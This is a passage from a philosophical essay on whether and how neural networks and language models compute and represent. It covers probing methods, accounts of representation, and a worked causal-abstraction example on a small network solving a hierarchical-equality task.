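They had also explained that the governor doesn't compute, because it controls the engine without converting signals into an internal medium used only for computing. Maley answers that the official definition doesn't require such a conversion, and that adding the requirement would come dangerously close to requiring representation. He is right about the definition, but his second point is weaker, because converting signals from one medium to another needn't create anything with content. For example, a solar panel converts light into current,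 but the current doesn't represent the light.

Piccinini's earlier remarks on logic gates suggest another answer. Locks don't combine into larger computing systems as gates do, because the turning of one lock's cylinder can't serve as the key to another. This would make the lock at most a trivial case, but it would still count as computing. Piccinini also made those remarks about digital mechanisms, not about the generic kind to which he assigns brains.

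A defender could also say that a lock's function is to keep a door shut. Like removing a cork, this requires something solid, so the rule about key heights doesn't capture the lock's whole function. This reply seems the most promising, but it makes the answer depend on how one states the function. The cylinder's function might be to distinguish one key from another, and the brain's might be to move a body.

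Engineers define a transformer's layer-by-layer arithmetic mathematically before any chip runs it, so the arithmetic is medium-independent by definition, and Maley's dilemma isn't a problem for it. But nobody defined the procedure "identify the animal, then look up its legs". If the network follows that procedure, training produced it, and researchers have to discover it from the network's behaviour, as they would with neurons. They then need a standard that would count the procedure as a computation without also counting the lock.

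### The same gear in a car and in a computer

Maley's other main example is the differential gear. In a car, it lets the wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds in a bend. In mechanical analog computers, the same device performed arithmetic on variables. In both places it responds only to rotation and follows the same rule. Maley concludes that the only relevant difference is that the rotation represents the value of a variable in the computer.

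In 2007 Piccinini left analog computers out of his account because they manipulate continuous variables instead of strings of digits, and he suggested that they were called "computers" partly by historical accident. His 2015 account includes them. Maley objects that many analog computers used discrete variables, and that they are analog because of how they represent. On his view, whether a network is an analog computer depends on whether and how its activations represent, so rounding them to 16 bits wouldn't settle the question.

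A defender of the mechanistic account can correctly say that the two gears have different functions, because one helps to steer a car and the other helps to work out a sum. But the second gear has its function because people want the sum, and they get it only by reading the gear's rotation as a number. The account may therefore still depend on content through the users' goals, even if content is not part of its definition of computing.

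Maley's own proposal keeps the mechanism and adds representation. On this account, a system computes if it processes representations and is sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. He accepts that a machine that turns meaningless strings into other meaningless strings therefore doesn't compute, even if it implements a Turing machine. He says the same of a person who shuffles meaningless marks by rule. Piccinini's argument from meaningless letters therefore won't persuade him, and it's hard to see what could settle the disagreement except a judgement about which definition is more useful.

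### Symbols without content

Dewhurst defends the mechanistic account against the objection that symbols need content to be the symbols they are. He says a voltage is an instance of a digit, not a representation of one. If two computers are internally identical, but one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market, Dewhurst holds that they do the same thing as computing mechanisms and that only the contents of their inputs and outputs differ. In his view, people who say the two compute different things are thinking of how people use them.

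Identifying digits by their voltages gives a definite answer, but it makes computation depend on the physical medium. Two gates would perform different computations if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100, or if one were electrical and the other hydraulic. If we take this view literally, the same weights would compute different things on two makes of chip, which medium independence was supposed to prevent.

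If we describe only the pattern of inputs and outputs, without the voltages, an AND gate and an OR gate are alike, as with Sprevak's gate. The problem is smaller in a circuit that contains both. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND, so the two kinds of gate remain distinct and only their names are left open. Piccinini regards such relabelling as a difference of notation. This much indeterminacy seems tolerable for a large network.

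Dewhurst later tried to do without functions as well as content. Coelho Mollo replies that Dewhurst must then accept that everything computes, and must rely on the explainer's perspective to make some computations more interesting than others.

### No representation without computation

Coelho Mollo aims to explain representation by computation, so he reverses Fodor's slogan and adopts Miłkowski's 2013 dictum that there is no representation without computation. He applies this only to the representations that cognitive scientists ascribe to parts of a cognitive system, so an ordinary thermometer isn't a counterexample.

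The explanation begins with what the mechanism is for, and uses this to identify its parts and the states it computes with. Only those states are candidates for representations. This excludes the brain's blood vessels, just as it excludes a laptop's fan and battery. The next step is to ask what these states could stand for, given how they interact and how they connect to the senses and muscles. Many possible contents would fit badly with what the states do. Coelho Mollo admits that this won't narrow the options to one, and he leaves the final choice to a theory of content.

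Coelho Mollo sees it as an advantage of his approach that functions can determine what a system computes without also having to determine what its states are about. Some theories give functions that second role, and say that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate. Critics of those theories object that evolution selects for success, which is not the same as accuracy.

A drawback of Coelho Mollo's account is that two physically identical systems can differ in whether they compute, because it ties functions to a history of design or selection. He compares this to a one-euro coin and a perfect counterfeit, which work equally well in a ticket machine although only one came from an authorised mint. For artificial cognitive systems, he expects functions to come from the intentions of designers and users, or indirectly from artificial processes that may resemble natural selection.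 He doesn't say whether training a network is such a process.

He also addresses his argument to people who already accept that cognition is computation over representations. He sets aside those who reject this, so he gives no reason to deny that a system could represent without computing. But anyone who accepts the dictum has to care which definition of computing is right. On the 2007 account, the hidden activations of a transformer probably aren't computational states of the network, so, given the dictum, none of them would represent a spider. The generic account leaves open that some do. This is dependence of existence, in the sense introduced at the start, because whether the hidden layers could contain any representations depends on what it takes to compute.

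Computation isn't enough for representation. Coelho Mollo says that only some computational states are representations, and Piccinini treats whether a system computes and whether it represents as separate questions. Before training, when its weights are still random, a transformer already turns sequences of tokens into scores by a general rule, as engineers built it to do. On the mechanistic account it computes, just as it will after training. Yet nobody would say that one of its hidden states represents a spider. If a hidden state of the trained network does represent a spider, it must be because of something that training added.

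## What makes an internal state a representation

A recent proof implies that a transformer's hidden states almost certainly contain all the information about the input even when its weights are random, so training doesn't add any. Carrying information therefore can't be enough to make a state a representation, though nearly every account requires it. The accounts disagree about what else a state needs, and only some of the proposed additions bring in assumptions about computation.

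### Why information is cheap

The entropy $H$ of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information between a property $Z$ of the input and a hidden state $R$ is the amount by which learning $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $Z$:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

Suppose half the sentences in a collection are in the past tense, so that $H(Z)$ is one bit. If the hidden state determines whether a sentence is in the past tense, $H(Z \mid R)$ is zero and the state carries one bit about tense. If the probability of past tense is still one half once we know the state, the state carries no information about it. We can calculate this from just the inputs, their probabilities and a record of the states, without a theory of computation.

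Suppose that a layer is injective, meaning that distinct inputs always give distinct activations. The activations then determine the input, so $H(Z \mid R)$ is zero for every property $Z$ of the input, including a sentence's tense and whether its number of vowels is prime. A probe powerful enough to store a list of inputs with their activations could recover either property.

It was natural to assume that transformers aren't injective, because several of their parts throw something away. Normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector and so loses its original length. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the standard kind of language model is almost surely injective from prompts to the final vector at the last position. The proof goes roughly as follows:

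1. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the network's weights $\theta$: $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$.
2. If the network's parts are analytic (very smooth functions, which a power series describes near every point), then so is $h$. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in it.
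3. $h$ is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for instance by making one attention head pick up the first token at which they differ.
4. So random initial weights separate the prompts with probability one. A step of training can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume onto the thin set, so training doesn't merge prompts either.

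The theorem has exceptions, including tokens with identical embeddings, activation functions with kinks, and rounded numbers. Real models use rounded numbers, so the experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same final vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only on restricted inputs, since the same layers map some arbitrary vectors to the same output. This restriction hardly matters for probing, because researchers probe networks on sentences.

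The information a state carries also doesn't determine what it represents. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and the statistics don't favour any one of these. The statistics also don't distinguish correct representations from mistaken ones. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image may reach left for a cup on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about where the cup is as anyone else's.

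### Restricting the probe

A common response is to use weak probes. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through activation space, so if it succeeds, the information is present in a simple form. Baker and colleagues call this a usable format. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object someone is looking at, but a linear probe couldn't extract it until the brain had processed those signals much further.

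Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check whether a probe's accuracy depends too much on what the probe itself learns. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

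| Probe for parts of speech | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but we can infer little about ELMo from the second one's success because it could learn almost anything. On a harder task, predicting which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

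The method attributes the control score to the probe, but the probe can memorise tags only because the activations identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenged this attribution after its own probing method ranked as the least selective by this measure, although another test had indicated the opposite. Researchers still use adapted forms of control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so that a probe can't score well just by detecting the position.

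Researchers who prefer linear probes assume that a network's later layers can easily extract the information that a linear probe can. Like the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, this assumption is about the network's arithmetic rather than what counts as computing.

Even a weak probe can detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of the language model LLaMA, and the probes got between 72% and 97% right. On negated versions of the statements, some did worse than chance. These probes had apparently learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the original statements. The activations still carried information about truth through that property, which shows how easily a state can meet the information condition.

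### Harding's three conditions

Suppose the language model BERT, after further training to judge grammar, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher explains the mistake by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what would make such an explanation true.

She starts with a system, a task and a chosen layer. Everything up to that layer turns the input into an activation vector, and everything after it turns the vector into an output. The activations represent a property, relative to the task, if they meet three conditions.

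| Condition | Requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train probes to predict the property |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform the task | Remove the information, leave the rest alone, and see whether performance falls |
| Misrepresentation | An activation can be wrong about the property | Change what the activation indicates and see whether the later layers treat the input accordingly |

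In the BERT example, a researcher could shift the state for "waltzes" until the probes classify it as a noun, then check whether the model accepts the sentence.

The task supplies a standard for calling a state mistaken, which the spider-and-ant swap lacked, because it comes with a measure of better and worse outputs. A state is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a label it doesn't have, and it is incorrect because that behaviour is bad by the standard of the task. The condition therefore needs a standard of success, which can come from the training objective without any theory of computation. There may be more than one such standard, because developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to do something else, and a state could be right by one objective and wrong by the other.

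### Four conditions and a verdict on language models

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman defends a longer list of conditions. He holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature (information), the system can exploit that information (exploitability), exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature (behaviour), and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour (role). Behaviour is robust if it would survive minor changes in circumstances. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

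The last two conditions exclude most incidental information. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but its owner doesn't use the map for anything related to ink, so the map doesn't represent ink. Researchers test these conditions on a network by changing the state and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. In the network trained on Othello, switching a square from "mine" to "yours" in the activations changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board.

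Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because correct representations needn't produce success, or incorrect ones failure. Someone who sticks to the highways can get around Toronto with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. This shows that error can be harmless, but hardly that an account of representation can do without error, since the example depends on the map being wrong about the side streets. Harding, moreover, says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse, which allows for cases like this one.

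Yetman concludes that representations drive some of what language models do, partly by ruling out the idea that a model is a huge look-up table of memorised inputs and outputs. Patel and Pavlick gave a model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the names were shuffled at random. When they rotated the whole scheme, so that every code had a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%. It is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairs, because they probably weren't in its training data.

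This argument by elimination is only as good as its list of rival explanations, which covers look-up tables and close relatives of them. Yetman doesn't rely entirely on it. He thinks that behaviour alone can never settle whether a system uses representations. For example, a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or may just have taken every right turn. The Othello experiment is better evidence because it changes the internal state itself. Yetman's conditions don't specify how a state gets its content, so we can't use them to tell whether a language model represents spiders or only the word "spider".

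### The job of a representation

A mousetrap can be explained without representations, even though its trigger has features that might seem to make it one. The trigger's position carries information about whether a mouse is there, and the trap uses this information to produce fairly robust mouse-related behaviour, in which the trigger plays a causal part. A falling twig can also set off the trap, which looks like an error.

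The philosopher William Ramsey calls the underlying demand the job description challenge. An account has to show how a physical state functions as a representation, and not just as a useful cause. He complains that researchers use the word so loosely that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman quotes this complaint and designed his conditions to address it. Yetman could answer that the mousetrap's behaviour isn't robust enough, but he also grants that robustness has no sharp limit that applies everywhere.

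Nicholas Shea says more about what the job is. He holds that many representational explanations appeal to internal states that have exploitable relations to the world, such as a correlation or the kind of correspondence a map has with a city. These states also interact in internal processes, and both the relations and the interactions serve some task or function. Harding describes a task function as a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. On Shea's account, a state's content is whatever it correlates or corresponds with through a relation that explains how the system performs that function.

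Functions alone leave several contents possible. Coelho Mollo describes the standard case, a circuit in toads that makes them snap at small dark moving spots. In a toad's usual surroundings such spots are insects, and insects are food, so evolution would have favoured the circuit whether its states meant "dark spot", "insect" or "food". Shea's account seems to count against "dark spot", because catching spots explains a toad's survival only if the spots are edible. A similar doubt arises about language models, whose training rewards them for predicting words.

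Shea also says that the internal processes are algorithms, so anyone who adopts his account needs, as a premise, some view of what it is for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. Harding builds on Shea but expressly leaves aside what it means for components to "implement algorithms". Coelho Mollo reads Ramsey as defining representation and computation in terms of each other. If that reading is right, Ramsey's demand can't be met without an account of computation either.

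### Correspondences are easy to find

Maps seem to meet Ramsey's challenge. The spatial relations between points on a map mirror those between places in the city, so we can plan a route on paper before walking it. According to Artiga (2024), philosophers introduced structural representation to pick out processes that are hard to explain without representations. A set of vehicles, such as the points on a map, corresponds to a set of things, such as the places in a city, if there is a mapping $\varphi$ from the first set to the second such that two vehicles $a$ and $b$ stand in some relation $R$ exactly when $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(b)$ stand in a relation $S$.

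Such a mapping is too easy to find. Any four hidden states can be matched one-to-one with any four cities in 24 ways. For each matching, we can list the pairs of states whose cities have a direct rail link. That list is a relation among the states, and it mirrors the rail links exactly. Representation also differs from resemblance in having a direction, since a city resembles its map but doesn't represent it.

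Defenders reply that the relation has to affect what the system does. If a network's later layers respond to the distances between its colour vectors, those distances can help represent the distances between colours. The list of rail links affects nothing in the network, so it doesn't count. This is a good reply, but defenders must then say which relations the system's operations are sensitive to. Coelho Mollo's rule that only computational states can be representations is one way to do this, though it doesn't narrow down what those states could correspond to in the world.

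### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan argues that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes. On her view, the mechanism's states have mathematical content essentially, as the arguments and values of that function. Theorists add talk of edges, cups or spiders as a gloss, to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. She thinks it is a mistake to look for a natural relation that gives a state this everyday content.

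Her best-known example comes from David Marr's theory of vision. An early stage of the visual system smooths the image and computes a second derivative of its brightness, written $\nabla^2 G * I$, where $I$ is the image and $G$ is a bell-shaped blur. The result crosses zero where brightness changes abruptly. We describe this stage as helping to detect edges because it is connected to eyes, in a world where abrupt changes in brightness often mark the edges of things. In an ear, as in Davies's thought experiment, the same mechanism would need a different gloss. The gloss has to fit the surroundings and the question the theorist is asking, but it isn't part of the theory proper.

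Applied to a language model, the view doesn't challenge any result about swaps or probes. The theory itself describes functions from vectors to vectors, and "spider" belongs to the gloss. The mathematical content of a representation claim therefore depends completely on a theory of computation, because somebody has to say which function the system computes. Its everyday content depends much less on that theory and varies with what the theorist wants to explain.

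Realists answer that content explains things that the mathematics leaves unexplained. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. An account of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route, but a single account of where it thinks the feeder is would cover them all. Egan could accept this, since a gloss can unify too. Shea also replies that natural selection and learning systematically produce systems that can be explained this way. If that is right, talk about content is useful because of the systems' history, which for a neural network includes training. This is a good reason to think that such talk tracks something real. Egan can still deny that a computational theory has to mention content, but then the dispute is mostly about what belongs in the theory.

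### Parts with jobs

Changing a state and checking whether the output changes may not settle the state's "use" or "role", even though both look like plain causal notions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing upsets other circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to the region's own function. In neural networks, later components can partly compensate when researchers delete an attention head, more on some inputs than on others.

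"Leave the rest alone" is also ambiguous, because what counts as the rest depends on how we divide the state into parts. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the next layer computes $2a + b$, which is 7. A researcher believes that $a$ carries the part of speech and deletes it by setting it to 0, leaving $b$ unchanged. The next layer now gives 1. But we can describe the same state equally well by $a$ and the sum $c = a + b$, which is 4. If we set $a$ to 0 and leave $c$ unchanged, $b$ has to become 4, and the next layer gives 4. Both experiments remove $a$ and keep "the rest", but they give different results for how much $a$ mattered.

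Harding answers that an intervention should leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. This helps if we know which other properties to check, and that depends on what else the later layers are doing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) faces the same obstacle with one of its criteria for belief, that the model uses the state in the way appropriate to a belief. It notes that this is hard to check because the model's overall algorithm remains opaque.

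Calling a state a representation involves an assumption about computation because of the kind of job a representation needs. Dividing a system into parts with jobs doesn't by itself involve one, since hearts and mousetraps have such parts too. But for a state to be used *as* standing for an animal, a later part of the network has to use it that way, for instance by taking an animal as input and returning its number of legs. That describes a step in an algorithm, and a different algorithm might have no such step. One way to test whether the step is there is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on the network with interventions on a proposed algorithm.

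Williams and colleagues doubt that any network has a single correct division into parts, which would complicate the test. Sparse autoencoders, for example, find more or fewer features in the same model depending on the experimenter's settings, and nobody has a principled reason for preferring one set of features to the others. Williams and colleagues suggest judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand. But then a part that holds the animal might appear in one good division of a language model and be missing from another equally good one. To decide whether the model represents the animal, a researcher must first say when a division into steps describes an algorithm that the network really carries out.

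## Computation as matching causal structure, worked on a small network

A common answer is that a network carries out an algorithm when its parts affect one another the way the algorithm's steps do. The rock warming in the sun goes through its temperatures in the right order, but none of its parts plays the role of a variable in the algorithm. The philosopher David Chalmers based an account of implementation on this difference, and interpretability researchers now use a more general version called causal abstraction.

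### Automata with parts

Putnam argues that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, treating the automaton's states as labels with no inner structure. Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account uses combinatorial state automata, in which each state is a list of values and rules determine each value from the previous list and any input.

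A two-digit binary counter cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its right-hand digit flips at every step, and its left-hand digit flips whenever the right-hand one is 1. A system that implements this automaton needs a separate part for each digit, and the parts must follow these rules even in situations that never come up. If someone changed the right-hand part from 0 to 1 while the counter stood at 00, the next state would have to be 10 instead of 01. We could divide the rock into two halves and label their temperatures, but heating one half wouldn't have the required effect on the other.

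The idea is older than the reply to Putnam, since Chalmers wrote *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) in 1993 and published it almost unchanged. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is a recent defence of it. The paper holds that implementation is a fact about a system's own organisation, because the system's mechanisms make systematic differences to later states when someone intervenes. A system doesn't implement a computation merely by passing through a sequence of states that an observer can later map onto it. Describing the system involves choices, but on this view those choices don't create the causal organisation they pick out.

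Miłkowski (2011) objects that specifying every computation as a combinatorial state automaton is too narrow for the behavioural sciences, where properties such as timing matter. The format also sets no limit on how complicated its rules can be, so such an automaton can perform any finite computation in a single step. Causal abstraction avoids the narrowness by accepting many kinds of computational model, but it doesn't by itself rule out an algorithm that does everything in one step.

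### Causal models and what it takes for two to match

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism. The simplest kind fixes a variable at a chosen value, regardless of the variables that normally affect it. Geiger and colleagues leave open exactly what counts as a computational model, but they require that it can be read as a causal model. In a Turing machine, for example, the variables can be the tape's cells at each moment, and an intervention fixes the symbol in a cell.

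Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of things, and the right answer is yes if the things within each pair are the same, or if they differ within each pair. Two squares and two smiling faces get a yes, and so do a square with a triangle and a smile with a frown. Two squares and a smile with a frown get a no. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, though two-year-olds need some symbolic help.

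The obvious algorithm checks whether the two inputs in each pair are equal, then compares the results. Let the inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$ be 0 or 1. Then $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$ and 0 otherwise, $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$ and 0 otherwise. This is a circuit of three XNOR gates, which are logic gates that output 1 exactly when their two inputs are equal. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 0 and $C$ is 0. If we hold $B_2$ at 1 with the same input, $C$ becomes 1.

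For a network $\mathcal{L}$ to match an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, we need a map $\tau$ from the network's states to the algorithm's states and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The condition is that for every intervention $i$ covered by $\omega$,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the algorithm under it. Both must produce the same state of the algorithm.

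In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, and a function maps the group's values to a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, but some network variables may belong to none. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any constructive abstraction can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values that need not be distinguished. A *translation* recodes the states of a model one-to-one in terms of new variables, without losing information, as when we describe a point on a map by its distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

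### A network worked by hand

The network that Geiger and colleagues use has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its fixed function is $\text{ReLU}(n) = \max(0, n)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer takes differences within each pair:

$$H_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$H_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad H_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

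At most one unit in each pair can be positive, so $H_1 + H_2$ is the distance $a = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $H_3 + H_4$ is the distance $b = |x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output adds the first two of these values, which come to $|a-b|$, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

$$Y = \text{ReLU}(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b))$$

An output of 0 means that the relations match, and a positive output means that they differ.

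| First pair | Second pair | $a$ | $b$ | Sum before the final ReLU | $Y$ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | differ |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | differ |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | match |

If the network added 0.99 times $a$ and $b$ instead of subtracting them, the last row would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. The formula in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version of the network subtracts them too. With inputs of 0 and 1, $|a - b|$ alone would solve the task, but the larger version represents each shape by a pair of random numbers, so the difference between two unlike shapes can vary in size. Subtracting nearly all of $a + b$ corrects for this variation.

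We match the network with the XNOR circuit by pairing each $A_i$ with $x_i$, $B_1$ with the group $\{H_1, H_2\}$, $B_2$ with $\{H_3, H_4\}$, and $C$ with $Y$. We ignore the second hidden layer. $B_1$ counts as 1 when $H_1 = H_2$, and $B_2$ counts as 1 when $H_3 = H_4$.

For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the network's first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), so $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and the output is 0.01, which means the relations differ. For an input whose last two members are equal, such as (0, 1, 0, 0), $H_3$ and $H_4$ are both 0. Copying these two values into the original run changes the first hidden layer to (0, 0, 0, 0) and the output to 0, so the relations now match. The corresponding step in the XNOR circuit is to set $B_2$ to 1, which changes $C$ from 0 to 1. The network and the circuit agree for every such swap.

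Not every grouping would work. If we paired $B_1$ with $\{H_1, H_3\}$, no function could map that group's values to $B_1$, because the inputs (0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both make $H_1$ and $H_3$ zero, but $B_1$ should be 0 for one and 1 for the other.

The match does not hold for every setting of the units. If we force both $H_3$ and $H_4$ to 5, the rule for $B_2$ gives 1, "same", because they are equal. But the network now behaves as if $b$ were 10. If the first pair is the same, the network outputs 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, "differ", while the circuit's answer is "match". Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the maps to values that some real input produces, which rules out this case because no input makes both units 5. The claim that the network implements the algorithm therefore covers only its normal range of states, not interventions that push it outside that range.

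We should expect the swaps to work here. $H_3$ and $H_4$ depend only on $x_3$ and $x_4$, so copying them from another run has the same effect on the output as changing those two inputs. We already know that the network solves the task. From the match, we also learn where it carries information about the second pair, which reaches the later layers only through these two units.

### How the units inherit a content

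In the XNOR circuit, $B_2$ meets Harding's three conditions for representing whether the second two things are the same. It carries the information, $C$ uses it, and setting $B_2$ to 0 when both faces are smiling gives it the wrong value and makes the answer wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part of the network with the same causal role inherits the content. So $H_3$ and $H_4$ together represent whether the second two are the same. Neither does so alone. For example, $H_3$ is 0 both when the two inputs are equal and when $x_4$ is larger.

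This is a clear case of dependence of identity, but the algorithm alone doesn't determine the content. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already represent shapes and faces and the output yes or no, and they set aside how this comes about.

Our description of what $B_2$ represents depends on that assumption. Suppose the four inputs stood for lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off. $B_2$ is 1 exactly when an even number of the last two lamps are on (none or both), and $C$ is 1 exactly when an even number of all four are on. The same circuit, with the same causes and effects, would tell odd from even. We would then naturally say that $B_2$ represents evenness and not sameness. The circuit's causal structure fits both descriptions equally well.

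Testing the network on inputs other than 0 and 1 helps distinguish the two interpretations. The inputs in (1, 1, 2, 0) add up to 4, an even number, so a device for telling odd from even should treat them like (0, 0, 0, 0). But the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "differ". This output fits sameness better, because the first two inputs are the same and the last two differ.

Geiger and colleagues also use new cases to determine what an internal state represents. Suppose a child passes the test with shapes and faces and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she has the general algorithm, she only has to treat the arrows as values of $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the rest works as before. If she fails with arrows, her internal state represents at best sameness within some limited domain. This seems right, but it means a causal match on one set of inputs doesn't determine what the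 internal state represents, even given what the inputs and outputs represent.

### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Another circuit, which we call the shortcut circuit, solves the same task by what looks like a different method. Its variable $D_1$ indicates whether the first two inputs are the same, but $D_1$ isn't used to compute anything else. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output $C$ just copies $D_2$. No variable separately indicates whether the last two inputs are the same.

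We can translate it into the XNOR circuit by renaming $D_1$ as $B_1$ and replacing $D_2$ with $B_2$, which is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. On (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $B_2$ is 0, which is correct because the last two inputs differ. In general, $D_2$ encodes whether the two relations match, so we can work out the second relation from $D_2$ and the first. The translation loses no information, since $D_2$ can be recovered from $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the same way, and the new variables follow exactly the rules of the XNOR circuit.

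Interventions can also be translated between the circuits, but less simply. In the XNOR circuit, we set $B_2$ to 1 by holding that one variable fixed. In the shortcut circuit, the equivalent is to replace the rule for $D_2$, so that it computes whether the first two inputs are the same instead of computing the answer from all four. On (1, 1, 1, 0), $D_2$ then becomes 1 and so does the output, as in the XNOR circuit.

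Geiger and colleagues propose a principle they call "no computation without abstraction". According to it, a system implements an algorithm only if some translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The shortcut circuit meets this condition. The principle states only that the condition is necessary, but they are inclined to treat it as sufficient too, because we can use the match to control the system in terms of the algorithm's variables. If the condition is sufficient, the shortcut circuit implements the XNOR algorithm.

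In the shortcut circuit, $D_1$ carries the information about whether the first two inputs are the same. But changing $D_1$ alone doesn't change the output, so the circuit doesn't use it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the vehicle representing "the first two are the same" can't simply be a set of states. They identify it with an operation on the circuit, in this case fixing $D_1$ at 1 and rewriting the rule for $D_2$ so that it depends only on the last two inputs. When the first two inputs are the same, this operation leaves the circuit's behaviour unchanged, and in that sense the circuit already represents them as the same.

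This makes the theory consistent, but it stretches the idea of a vehicle. An operation that nobody performs isn't an item in the running system, and saying that it would make no difference if performed describes the whole circuit's behaviour. One could fairly conclude that the shortcut circuit has the right input–output behaviour but doesn't represent the relations.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that the shortcut circuit doesn't really use the XNOR algorithm. They attribute this intuition to our interest in predicting what a system will do in new cases. The XNOR algorithm can be extended to arrows by bringing them in through $A_3$ and $A_4$, and the old comparison then applies to them. If the supposed vehicles are foreign to how a system works, there is little reason to expect the system to extend the algorithm this way. They admit that implementation in their sense is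 not enough for predicting behavior in new cases.

The principle also doesn't settle the earlier disputes. Shagrir's gate has both AND and OR as constructive abstractions, one for each grouping of its voltages, so the principle doesn't determine which of them the gate computes. It is compatible with the semantic view, which can add that content determines the function. The principle also doesn't separate things that compute from things that don't. Researchers have used causal abstraction to analyse weather patterns, and Maley's cylinder lock has a causal model too. If the principle is meant to be sufficient as well as necessary, we have to either explain on other grounds why the lock's model isn't computational or accept that the lock computes.

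### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

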